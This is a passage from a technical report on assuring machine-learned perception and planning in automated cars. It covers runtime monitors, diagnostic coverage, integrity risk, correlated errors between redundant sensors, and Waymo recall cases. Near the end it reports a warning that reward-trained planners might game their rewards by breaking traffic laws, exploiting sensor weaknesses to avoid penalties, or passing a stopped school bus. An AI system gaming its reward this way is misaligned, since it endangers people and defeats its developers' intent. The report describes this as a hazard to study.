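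*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a similar problem in aviation. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the network has not formed the internal features its answer should depend on. The paper proposes discarding the answer when those features are missing.

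This may work well for landing, because a runway should be in view during an aircraft's final approach. It would be harder to use for pedestrians. Most stretches of road have nobody on them, so missing pedestrian features usually mean that the road is clear.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from outside the training distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead reject inputs on which the network is wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. The network can also be wrong on inputs from the training distribution.

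The researchers' examples come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An image classifier recognised a cat in a photograph that they had brightened far beyond normal, but mistook a frog in an unaltered photograph for a ship. An out-of-distribution monitor checks only whether the input is familiar, so even a perfect one would reject the brightened cat and accept the misclassified frog.

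The boundary of the training distribution is also hard to define. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the original photographs, 80.4% of slightly brightened ones and 37.9% of very bright ones, but it isn't clear at which of these levels an image falls outside the distribution.

Guérin and colleagues then tested how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which images they had added or altered. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. Some sets contained objects from unknown classes, on which the network is always wrong, but in most of these tests the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or manipulated by an attacker.

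The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 images of unknown objects. It makes 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 94% of the errors. With only 100 images of unknown objects, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. If familiar scenes are much more common than unfamiliar ones on the road, the share of errors caught there could be closer to 14%.

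Later research has partly adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is in distribution.

Some researchers, including Guérin, still defend out-of-distribution monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which he co-wrote with Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), keeps them as one of three complementary kinds of monitor. The argument for them is that whatever disturbs a network also affects a monitor that reads the network's internal values, but does not affect a simple check on the image.

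The study tested monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. When the images had severe noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them. A monitor of the network's internal values caught about 6% of these errors, while a monitor of simple image properties such as brightness caught all of them.

However, the image monitor did this by rejecting every image, including the 18% that the network got right. With mild noise, it rejected almost every image, although the network was still right on 68% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare. The monitor was less dependable with other kinds of damage, and caught only about 16% of the errors caused by medium frosted blur.

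### Early detectors and SMIRK

Out-of-distribution detection often causes many false alarms, even when used for its intended purpose. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested three detection methods on four networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used three sets of 10,000 outliers: photographs of other objects, house numbers and random noise.

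When the threshold was strict enough to catch 95% of the photographs of other objects, the methods also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar images. When it was set to catch 95% of the house numbers, they rejected between 10% and 67% of the familiar images. Results for noise depended on the network, although noise should have been easy to detect. For one network, a method caught 95% of the noise while rejecting only 0.5% of the familiar images. Another network was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs, and one method rated a noise image as more normal than a familiar image in about 94% of comparisons.

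Henriksson and colleagues found that detection generally improved with the accuracy of the network. They tested on small photographs rather than driving scenes, so their percentages don't apply directly to a car. But the large differences between networks suggest that a developer can't rely on a monitor's published results and has to test the monitor again with the actual detector.

SMIRK's safety cage is an out-of-distribution monitor against ghost braking, so an alarm stops the car from braking for a doubtful detection. This is reasonable for a false detection, but if the monitor rejects a real pedestrian because she looks unusual, the car won't brake for her. Rejecting the input also doesn't help when the network has missed a pedestrian, because the car wasn't going to brake anyway.

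Borg and colleagues also report that training on simulated images particularly limits the validity of negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects its designers included, and a real road has many more that a network could mistake for a person. This makes it hard to judge from SMIRK's data how well a monitor would prevent ghost braking on a real road.

By 2024, researchers had developed many monitoring methods but reached few firm conclusions. Ferreira and colleagues write that studies used different evaluation methods and reached conflicting results. They mention an earlier comparison in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers.

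### Evaluations from 2026

Dario and colleagues also tested their runway detector on 2,212 undamaged images, each showing one runway. The network made an error on 20.2% of them. The study used three monitors, each of which could reject an image:

- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle lie within the limits for a normal approach.
- The out-of-distribution monitor checks the image's brightness, saturation, edges and a measure of how varied its pixels are.
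- The out-of-model-scope monitor compares the network's internal values for each detected runway with the values for correct detections in training.

Together, they caught about half of the errors but also wrongly rejected 31% of all images. By comparison, a monitor that rejected 20% of all images at random would catch about 20% of the errors.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
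| ODD | 23% | 21% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

On these images, the first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors, although the ODD monitor is still useful for enforcing the limits of the design. The third was nearly twice as good as chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

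The best recent result comes from a monitor trained on examples of the detector's failures. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) labelled images from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, as "unsafe" if a detector missed at least one person in them. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two diverge.

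Zimmermann and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen safe one; random guessing would score 50%. Their monitor scored 92.9%, while three out-of-distribution methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%. This supports Guérin's argument, although they acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair because only their monitor was trained on labelled failures.

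When the monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% in all images. The percentage rises because the monitor rejects images in which the detector missed people, but the monitor doesn't find those people. In the accepted images, the detector still missed nearly one person in six. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate would also mean 1,800 false alarms in an hour of driving in which the detector missed no one.

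Some of this performance may come from recognising crowds. If a detector has a 10% chance of missing each person, independently of the others, it will miss someone in 10% of images with one person and 65% of images with ten. A monitor could score quite well just by flagging images with many people.

The monitor was also much less effective on unfamiliar images. Across six new kinds of image, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, it raised the share of people found from 29.1% to only 34.2%. The paper's results don't support its conclusion, which gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image. On sketches, one of the out-of-distribution methods did better than the new monitor, which is some evidence for keeping such methods for very unusual inputs.

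In the most recent study, *TRIM* (2026), Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati monitored a lidar detector on driving data from the nuScenes validation set. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, or placed one more than 3 metres from its true position. This happened in 918 of 6,019 frames.

The monitor summarises the detector's internal values in each frame and looks for patterns over several frames. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 68.6% to 70.4%. Using the detector's highest confidence score gave an AUROC of 43.6%, which is worse than chance (50%), probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects and so have more chances of a high score.

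The table below shows the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms for the best version. The last column follows from the number of frames in the test.

| Error frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Since 15% of all frames contain an error, an alarm at the strictest setting raises the probability of an error only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to about 4%, but this happens in only about a fifth of the frames. Yatbaz and colleagues describe their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation and don't propose it as a safety mechanism by itself.

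### Does diagnostic coverage carry over?

Engineers can apply the formula for the residual failure rate of hardware to a learned detector. Suppose it makes 10⁻³ hazardous errors per hour and a monitor catches 90% of them in time. The remaining rate is

10⁻³ · (1 − 0.9) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

To reach 10⁻⁸ per hour, the limit for random hardware failures at ASIL D, the monitor would need 99.999% coverage, meaning it could miss only one hazardous error in 100,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch about 300,000 independent hazardous errors without missing any. At 10⁻³ hazardous errors per hour, the developers would have to drive for about 300 million hours to collect that many.

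A monitor can also raise false alarms. If it does so in 0.1% of frames, a camera with ten frames a second causes 36 false alarms an hour. Responding only after three alarms in a row would make false responses extremely rare if false alarms were independent, but they probably cluster, as misses do. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the 36 frames form about 3.6 runs an hour, and about three of these last long enough to trigger a response. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, which the car may need for braking.

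The car also needs a safe response to each alarm. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a driver can be dangerous when there is little time to react, as can emergency braking on a motorway. The lidar monitor indicates only that something is missing, not where. If the car brakes at every alarm, it brakes for false alarms too. If it switches off emergency braking, it can't protect a pedestrian the detector missed.

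There is also a more basic reason to doubt that a monitor could reach 99.999%. Suppose the detector only has to report whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. If a monitor could always tell when the answer was wrong, the car could reverse each wrong answer and always have the right one. Such a monitor would have to solve the detection problem better than the detector does. It can have advantages, such as a larger network or more computing time, but it may be better to give these to the detector.

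Even a modest coverage figure means less for a learned detector than for hardware. Engineers can list a memory chip's faults and measure coverage on all of them or on a sample, and a checksum catches a flipped bit equally reliably wherever the chip is used.

There is no such list of the scenes that cause perception errors, so the coverage holds only for the mix of scenes in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the misses caused by a dirty lens and 20% of those caused by umbrellas. If dirt causes 80% of the misses in the test, the measured coverage is

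0.8 · 99% + 0.2 · 20% = 83%

If dirt causes only 20% of the misses on the road, the coverage falls to 36%, although neither the monitor nor the detector has changed.

A monitor's coverage also depends on which errors are counted. *LFA* (2026), a study of monitors for driving cameras, labels each frame by whether the detector missed an object, because average accuracy scores can hide individual misses. But Kaul and colleagues found that most errors are not dangerous. If 80 of 100 errors are harmless, a monitor that catches all 80 but only 10 of the 20 dangerous ones still has 90% coverage.

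Finally, the test labels contain mistakes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked the labels of several public datasets and reduced the share of missing objects by 50% to 72%, with the largest reduction for the driving dataset KITTI. If the labellers and the detector both miss a pedestrian, the test counts the frame as correct and counts a monitor's justified alarm as a false alarm.

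### Integrity risk

Satellite navigation has a more exact measure of silent error, called integrity risk. This is the probability that the position error exceeds a set limit (the alert limit) without the system raising an alarm within a set time (the time to alert). The probability applies to a stated period, such as an hour of flight or a single landing approach.

A receiver can't measure its true position error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small probability. It raises an alarm if the protection level is larger than the alert limit. Suppose the alert limit is 40 metres and the protection level is 25 metres, so there is no alarm. If the true error is 30 metres, the protection level is wrong but the position is still accurate enough to use. If the true error is 60 metres, the aircraft is using a dangerously wrong position without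 a warning.

Integrity risk takes into account how often errors occur, which coverage does not. For a detector, it would be roughly

integrity risk = rate of hazardous errors · share with no alarm in time

A detector that makes 10⁻³ hazardous errors per hour and has a monitor with 99% coverage has an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A detector that makes 10⁻⁶ hazardous errors per hour has an integrity risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour even without a monitor, which is ten times lower.

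For the pedestrian detector, developers could take the limits from the earlier braking example at 50 km/h, in which the car had about 6 metres to spare. An alert limit of 5 metres for overestimating the distance would leave a margin of about one metre. The car could also tolerate a delay of four frames, so the time to alert, including the car's response to the alarm, would be at most 0.4 seconds. The monitor wouldn't need to detect an error in a single frame, and an alarm that came a second too late wouldn't count as a detection.

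Yatbaz and colleagues note that some researchers call their field "integrity monitoring", but the evaluations above don't report integrity risk in this full sense. The closest measure is the "residual hazard" that Dario and colleagues use, the share of images in which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the result. It was 10.5% for the runway detector with all three monitors. By a similar calculation from the lidar results, about 0.8% of all frames contain an error without an alarm if the monitor catches 95% of error frames. At that setting, the alarm is on in 79% of frames.

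Neither figure includes a time to alert, and both count single frames rather than dangerous sequences of errors. To calculate an integrity risk, developers would have to check for each dangerous sequence whether an alarm came in time.

An equivalent of the protection level is also hard to find. Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction among the methods for handling uncertainty. In object detection, it can enlarge each box by a margin that was enough for, say, 95% of the objects in a set of labelled images. This margin is fairly similar to a protection level for position, but the 95% holds only on average and only for images like those in the set. It is also far from what a safety goal at ASIL D would require. The method doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

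A monitor that works only from the detector's image has no spare measurement to check that image against. If an umbrella hides most of a pedestrian from the camera, the monitor has no other view of her. Satellite navigation receivers, by contrast, often have a spare measurement. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With a fifth, it can check whether the measurements agree, and so detect a faulty signal without knowing its true position.

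## Redundant channels and the errors they share

A second sensor gives a car a redundant measurement, as a fifth satellite does for a satellite navigation receiver. Suppose the car has a camera and a lidar, each with its own detector. If only one of these channels reports a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong. Software can detect this disagreement without knowing whether a pedestrian is actually there.

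### What a comparison reveals

Two channels that answer a yes/no question can give four pairs of answers:

| Camera | Lidar | If a pedestrian is there | If the road is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Both are right | Both report the same ghost |
| Nothing | Pedestrian | The camera missed her | The lidar reports a ghost |
| Pedestrian | Nothing | The lidar missed her | The camera reports a ghost |
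| Nothing | Nothing | Both missed her | Both are right |

When both channels miss a pedestrian, the car receives the same two outputs as it would on an empty road, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The first row contains the opposite error, such as both channels mistaking a shop-window mannequin for a person.

In the two middle rows, the channels disagree. Either channel could be wrong, and their outputs would be the same in both cases, so comparing them detects an error but doesn't show which channel made it. Error rates can be used to guess which one did. If camera misses cause twice as many of these conflicts as lidar ghosts, assuming the camera is wrong will be correct two times out of three.

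Comparison works better for quantities such as distance, because two channels can be wrong by different amounts. When a low wall hid a woman's feet, the camera estimated her distance as 28.9 metres instead of 20. If a lidar overestimated the same distance by 3 metres, the two values would still differ by almost 6 metres.

The car also has to record the disagreement. Many systems fuse their sensor data, combining it into one list of objects and giving less weight to a degraded sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this can hide the degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. Like the memory that repairs a stuck cell on every read and never reports it, the car still produces correct output but has lost its protection against the next error.

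### How many wrong channels can tests identify?

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied a similar problem in which processors test each other and a broken processor may give false results. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) applied their theory to perception, and *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) developed it further.

The theory represents a system as a diagnostic graph. In its simplest form, each node is a module, such as the camera detector, and each edge is a test that compares the outputs of two modules. The results of all the tests form a syndrome. A system is κ-diagnosable if, whenever no more than κ modules are wrong, the syndrome identifies exactly which ones.

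Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each measure the distance to the same pedestrian. Software tests every pair of channels, and a test passes if the two distances differ by less than 2.5 metres. Suppose also that a test always passes when both channels are right and always fails when exactly one is wrong.

| Wrong channels | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
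| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lidar and radar, with different values | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Lidar and radar, with the same value | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| All three, with the same value | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If at most one channel can be wrong, only the first four rows are possible. Their syndromes all differ, so the system is 1-diagnosable. If two channels can be wrong, an error shared by the lidar and the radar could produce the same syndrome as a wrong camera. The software would then identify the camera as faulty, even though it is the only channel that is right.

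For N modules and tests of this kind, a system is κ-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

1. κ is at most (N − 1)/2.
2. Every module takes part in at least κ tests.
3. For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q modules shares tests with more than q modules outside the group.

The first condition allows no faults to be identified with two modules, one with three and two with five. Four modules still allow only one, because they can split two against two. The third condition rules out tests that are too clustered. Suppose six modules form two groups of three, with tests only inside each group. They meet the first two conditions for two faults, but if both faults are in the same group, the two faulty modules can outvote the third.

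### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tried this on the Apollo driving system in a simulator. Apollo's camera, lidar and radar modules each report obstacles, and a fourth module fuses their lists. Three tests compare each of the six pairs of outputs on the number, positions and classes of obstacles, making 18 tests in total.

The nodes in this graph are failure modes, so one module can have several. Under the assumption about tests used above, the graph is 3-diagnosable, meaning that the test results are enough to identify every failure mode present as long as there are no more than three. A missed pedestrian counts as two failure modes, one for the module and one for its output. If two channels miss the same pedestrian, there are four failure modes, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

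The guarantee fails if a test can pass when one output is wrong. For example, if a pedestrian is 20 metres away, the camera reports 23 metres and the lidar 21, the camera's error exceeds the limit of 2.5 metres, but the two values differ by only 2 metres.

Without a guarantee, software can still look for the most plausible explanation. One method searches for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. Another uses a factor graph to look for the most probable set of faults, based on the probability of each fault and how often each test detects it or raises a false alarm. A third trains a graph neural network to predict the faults from the test results.

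Antonante and colleagues compared these with two simple rules. The middle column shows the share of failure modes that each method correctly classified as present or absent. The last column shows how often each method correctly judged whether anything was wrong.

| Method | Failure modes | Anything wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame both outputs in every failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Blame the output of the less reliable module | 92.4% | 89.1% |
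| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 76.7% |

The factor graph was only slightly better at locating faults than a fixed ranking of the modules by reliability. It was worse at detecting that a fault existed, because it can treat a failed test as a false alarm. About 85% of the failures it reported were real, but it found only 67% of those that occurred, so its accuracy alone does not show how many faults it missed. The 165 test samples came from the same ten scenarios as the training samples, so performance in new scenes could be lower.

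The probabilistic model of a test has a further weakness. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of reacting to each wrong output and a 2% chance of a false alarm for each correct one. The probability that the test fails is then

1 − 0.1 · 0.98 ≈ 90% if one output is wrong

1 − 0.1 · 0.1 = 99% if both are wrong

The model treats two wrong outputs as easier to detect than one. For two channels that miss the same pedestrian, the opposite is true.

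Another scenario, in which a deer crosses the road, shows that comparing sensors can reveal an error but can also miss one that the sensors share. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera didn't, so a test failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped for a few metres. It returned when the radar detected the deer again.

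In ten runs of this scenario at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average of 7.5 seconds' warning. However, it depended entirely on the radar; without it, the camera and the lidar would both have indicated an empty road.

### Dependent failures in ISO 26262

Engineers who rely on redundancy under ISO 26262 have to analyse dependent failures, which occur together more or less often than their separate probabilities would suggest. The standard distinguishes two kinds:

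- In a common cause failure, one event makes both channels fail. For example, a voltage dip in a shared power supply resets the camera's computer and the lidar's.
- In a cascading failure, one channel's failure makes the other fail. For example, a faulty camera computer floods a shared data line, and the lidar's measurements arrive too late.

The analysis can affect how rigorously developers have to build each channel. ISO 26262 lets them split an ASIL D requirement between two elements that each meet ASIL B, provided the elements are sufficiently independent. For software at ASIL D, the edition that Salay and colleagues analysed highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. They suggest using it for pedestrian detection, with recognisers that have different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them reveals a possible error.

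The usual remedies are separate chips, power supplies and data lines. These work well against the two failures above, but learned channels can still share errors for other reasons:

- **Training data.** If the developers recorded both sensors on the same drives and met nobody in a wheelchair, neither detector has learned from an example.
- **Labels.** Labellers may mark people in the camera images and let software copy the boxes to the lidar data. Anyone they skip is then missing from both training sets.
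- **Weather.** Fog obscures the camera image and scatters the lidar's laser pulses.
- **Hard scenes.** A black coat at night gives the camera little contrast and may reflect little of the lidar's light. A parked van can hide a child from both sensors.

Learned channels can also share errors when they are arranged in a cascade. If the lidar detector examines only the places where the camera detector has found something, it will also miss any pedestrian the camera detector misses.

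An analysis of common causes should cover development faults and environmental conditions, so a careful team could identify some of the reasons redundant channels make the same errors. But a sparse training set isn't necessarily a fault, and fog is a triggering condition under ISO 21448 rather than a fault. A team that looks only for shared faults could conclude that the channels are independent even though they regularly miss the same people.

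Ferreira and colleagues write that a backup sensor can help when images are degraded, but not when familiar objects look unusual, such as an overturned truck or people in winter clothes. This is convincing if the backup also has to recognise the object. A lidar that only checks whether something solid blocks the lane doesn't have to identify it, so its errors should overlap less with the camera's. However, it may also stop the car for a large cardboard box.

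### From one in a million to one in 10,000

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with a probability of

0.001 · 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million encounters. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the probability for two channels with the same miss rate p is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If two channels each miss a person in 1 of 1,000 encounters and their misses are independent (a correlation, ρ, of 0), both will miss the same person about once in a million encounters. With ρ = 0.1, which many people would call a weak correlation, both miss about once in 10,000 encounters, or 100 times as often. With ρ = 1, the channels always miss the same people.

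If the camera's and lidar's misses have a correlation of 0.1, the lidar misses about 10% of the people the camera misses, instead of the 0.1% it would miss if the channels were independent. In hardware diagnostics terms, the lidar covers about 90% of the camera's misses. The correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the detectors. Halving both miss rates would make joint misses a quarter as frequent if the channels were independent, but only about half as frequent if the correlation stayed at 0.1.

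Hard scenes can produce such a correlation without any connection between the channels. Suppose each channel misses 9% of pedestrians in dense fog and 0.01% elsewhere, and 1% of encounters happen in dense fog. Each channel still misses about one in 1,000 overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss the same pedestrian with a probability of

0.01 · 0.09² + 0.99 · 0.0001² ≈ 0.00008

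or about once in 12,000 encounters, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, gives an example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After allowing for the small sample, their estimated miss rates are roughly 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100 times as much data.

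The example starts by assuming that the sensors are independent, because they work on different physical principles, and BMW's framework analyzes dependent performance separately. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of sensors, the failure probability would be at least 25 times as high.

### Measured correlations

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measures how strongly the errors of neural networks correlate on small images of letters, digits and everyday objects.

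| Networks | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Letters, same training images | 0.71 |
| Letters, separate training images | 0.58 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), same training images | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), separate training images | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Digits seen from different angles | about 0.25 |

Changing the network design or starting weights made almost no difference. Separate training images helped somewhat, and separate views helped most, which supports the case for different sensors. But even with separate views, the errors were far from independent. Five networks each recognised about 75% of the digits. If their errors had been independent, at least three of the five would have been right on 90% of the digits, but the actual figure was about 82%.

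The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 on the images where the networks were most certain, and between 0.23 and 0.45 where they were least certain. Networks rarely make mistakes when they are very certain, so the highest values may be based on only a few errors. If the pattern holds, a second network helps least with confident errors, which a monitor of the first network's uncertainty would also miss.

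Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train two networks to make different errors. When one network was wrong about an image, a penalty discouraged the other from favouring the same wrong answer. A mild penalty reduced the correlation between their errors to about 0.5 and made the pair slightly more accurate. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but this was of little use because the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

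These correlations count every image that both networks get wrong, even if one reads an "a" as an "o" and the other reads it as an "e". Comparing their outputs would reveal that error. On a yes/no question, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, two wrong networks always give the same answer, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

The results don't transfer directly to cars. Gottschalk and colleagues describe them as preliminary and note that cameras, lidars and radars differ more from one another than two views of the same digit do. The 0.1 in the example above could be too high or too low for a real car, so developers have to measure the correlation on their own sensors, with labels that don't come from either channel. If the labellers work only from the camera images, they may overlook the same people the camera detector misses, and the test will not count those joint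 misses.

Proving that a correlation is low is as hard as proving that joint misses are rare. To use the one-in-a-million figure, developers would have to show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001. The paper's method requires around three million independent encounters to show this, even if the measured correlation is zero. With that many encounters, developers could test both channels together and count the joint misses directly.

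Shared errors also limit how much redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, in their most favourable scenario, showing directly that a perception system is much safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but if their errors had a correlation of only 0.01, the number would be 37 billion.

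### Camera-only and multi-sensor cars

Developers disagree about whether a car needs sensors other than cameras. Tesla, which removed radar from its cars, is the best-known proponent of using only cameras. Proponents favor this approach partly because it costs less and partly because conflicting readings between sensors cause problems.

When two channels disagree, the car needs a rule for whether to brake. If it brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, the channels in the example above miss one person in 10,000, but the car also brakes for false detections from either channel. If it brakes only when both report a pedestrian, it avoids most false detections but misses 1.9 people in 1,000, almost twice as many as with one channel. SMIRK follows the second rule, braking only when its radar and its network both respond. This suits a car with a driver, where braking for a false detection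 had the higher ASIL. In a driverless car, neither rule is satisfactory, because missing a pedestrian and braking for a false detection can both be ASIL D.

A third channel allows a majority vote, so one wrong channel can't cause a missed detection or a false one by itself. But it adds cost, and two channels that share an error can still outvote the correct one.

Sensors can also disagree when both are working. An oncoming car closing at 100 km/h comes 2.8 metres nearer in a tenth of a second, so two correct measurements taken that interval apart would fail an agreement test with a 2.5-metre limit unless the software corrected for the delay. Vibration and heat can also shift a sensor slightly, so that the camera and the lidar place the same person in different positions. Each extra sensor adds more delays and shifts to correct.

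The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues instead that cameras are not sufficient alone, although they recognise objects well by colour and texture, and it warns against relying too heavily on any single sensor. A lidar measures distance directly, so a wall hiding a pedestrian's feet doesn't mislead it as it does the camera. The survey also acknowledges that snow and fog affect lidar, that calibration makes a system harder to deploy, and that safety has to be balanced against affordability.

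Conflicting readings are a weak reason to remove a good sensor, although they do cause problems. If the camera misses a pedestrian and the lidar detects her, removing the lidar ends the conflict but leaves her undetected. The case for removal is stronger when the second sensor is poor. If 95 out of 100 conflicts are false radar detections caused by bridges and metal signs, a car that brakes for every conflict brakes needlessly 95 times to avoid five misses. Its developers might reduce the risk more by improving the camera detector.

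A camera-only car can still have some redundancy, for instance if several cameras have overlapping views. One camera may see a pedestrian whom a pillar hides from another, and a dirty lens affects only one camera. But darkness and fog affect them all, and if they share a network, every gap in its training data also affects them all.

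## Errors in learned planning

A camera and a lidar can check each other because a pedestrian is either on the road or not. A driverless car also has to predict what the pedestrian will do next and then plan its own path and speed. Developers increasingly use machine learning for both tasks. Two good planners can produce different plans for the same scene, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

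### No single correct plan

Suppose the software predicts a 4% chance that a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road. If she steps out, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, because about 4 in 100 people with that prediction should do so. Engineers therefore have to judge many such predictions together. If 10 in 100 people step out, the software underestimates the danger. A single prediction is clearly wrong only if it leaves out a likely future. STEAM, the model of error sequences, gives the example of ruling out a turn that another vehicle could plausibly make.

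A plan has no true value to compare it with, but ISO 26262's definition of an error also allows comparison with a specified value, which for a plan means the policy the car should follow. Suppose the policy is to slow down when the chance of someone stepping out reaches 5%. A car that keeps its speed when the chance is 4% and hits the pedestrian has followed its policy. Whether 5% was the right limit depends on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined from a recording of the scene.

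Developers often train planners to imitate human drivers, and they can measure error as the distance from the path the human took. This measure can rate an unsafe plan above a safe one. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide road and the human driver passes 2 metres to its left. A plan that passes 2 metres to its right is safe but lies 4 metres from the human's path, while a plan that hits the box lies only 2 metres from that path and so has the smaller error.

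Planners can also learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Salay and colleagues warn that such a planner might break traffic laws to arrive sooner. It might also exploit a sensor weakness that hides how close it is to other cars, and so avoid the penalty for driving too close. They argue that these hazards fit ISO 26262 because engineers can trace them to faults in the reward.

A fault in a planner's reward can be hard to spot. For example, a reward might deduct one point per second of delay and 50 points for passing a stopped school bus. If the children take 60 seconds to board, waiting loses more points than passing, so the planner learns to pass. Testing the planner against its reward would not reveal the problem, because passing the bus gets the better score.

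### False pictures, bad plans and bad policies

A dangerous plan can arise in three ways:

| Case | Example | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan, false picture | The detector misses a pedestrian, and the car keeps its speed, as it should on an empty road | Perception |
| Bad plan, true picture | The car detects her walking towards the road but wrongly predicts that she will stop at the kerb | Prediction or planning |
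| Plan that follows a bad policy | The car predicts her path correctly, but the policy allows it to pass 30 centimetres from her | The policy |

Engineers can replay a recording to determine whether a dangerous plan resulted from a perception error, a planning error or a bad policy. They first correct the list of objects and run the planner again. If the new plan is safe, the perception error caused the danger. If it is still dangerous, they check whether it violates the policy. If it does, the fault is in the plan; otherwise, it is in the policy.

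Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show that real cases can be harder to separate. The facts come from reports Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The water was impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception had detected the hazard, so the error was in either the plan or the policy. The report doesn't state whether the policy required the car to stop. Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the ODD by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, but didn't change the planner.

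In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The two causes can interact. If the software assigns only a 40% probability to the cones marking a construction zone, a planner that weighs risks may reasonably steer between them to avoid a more certain danger in the car's own lane. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

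### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

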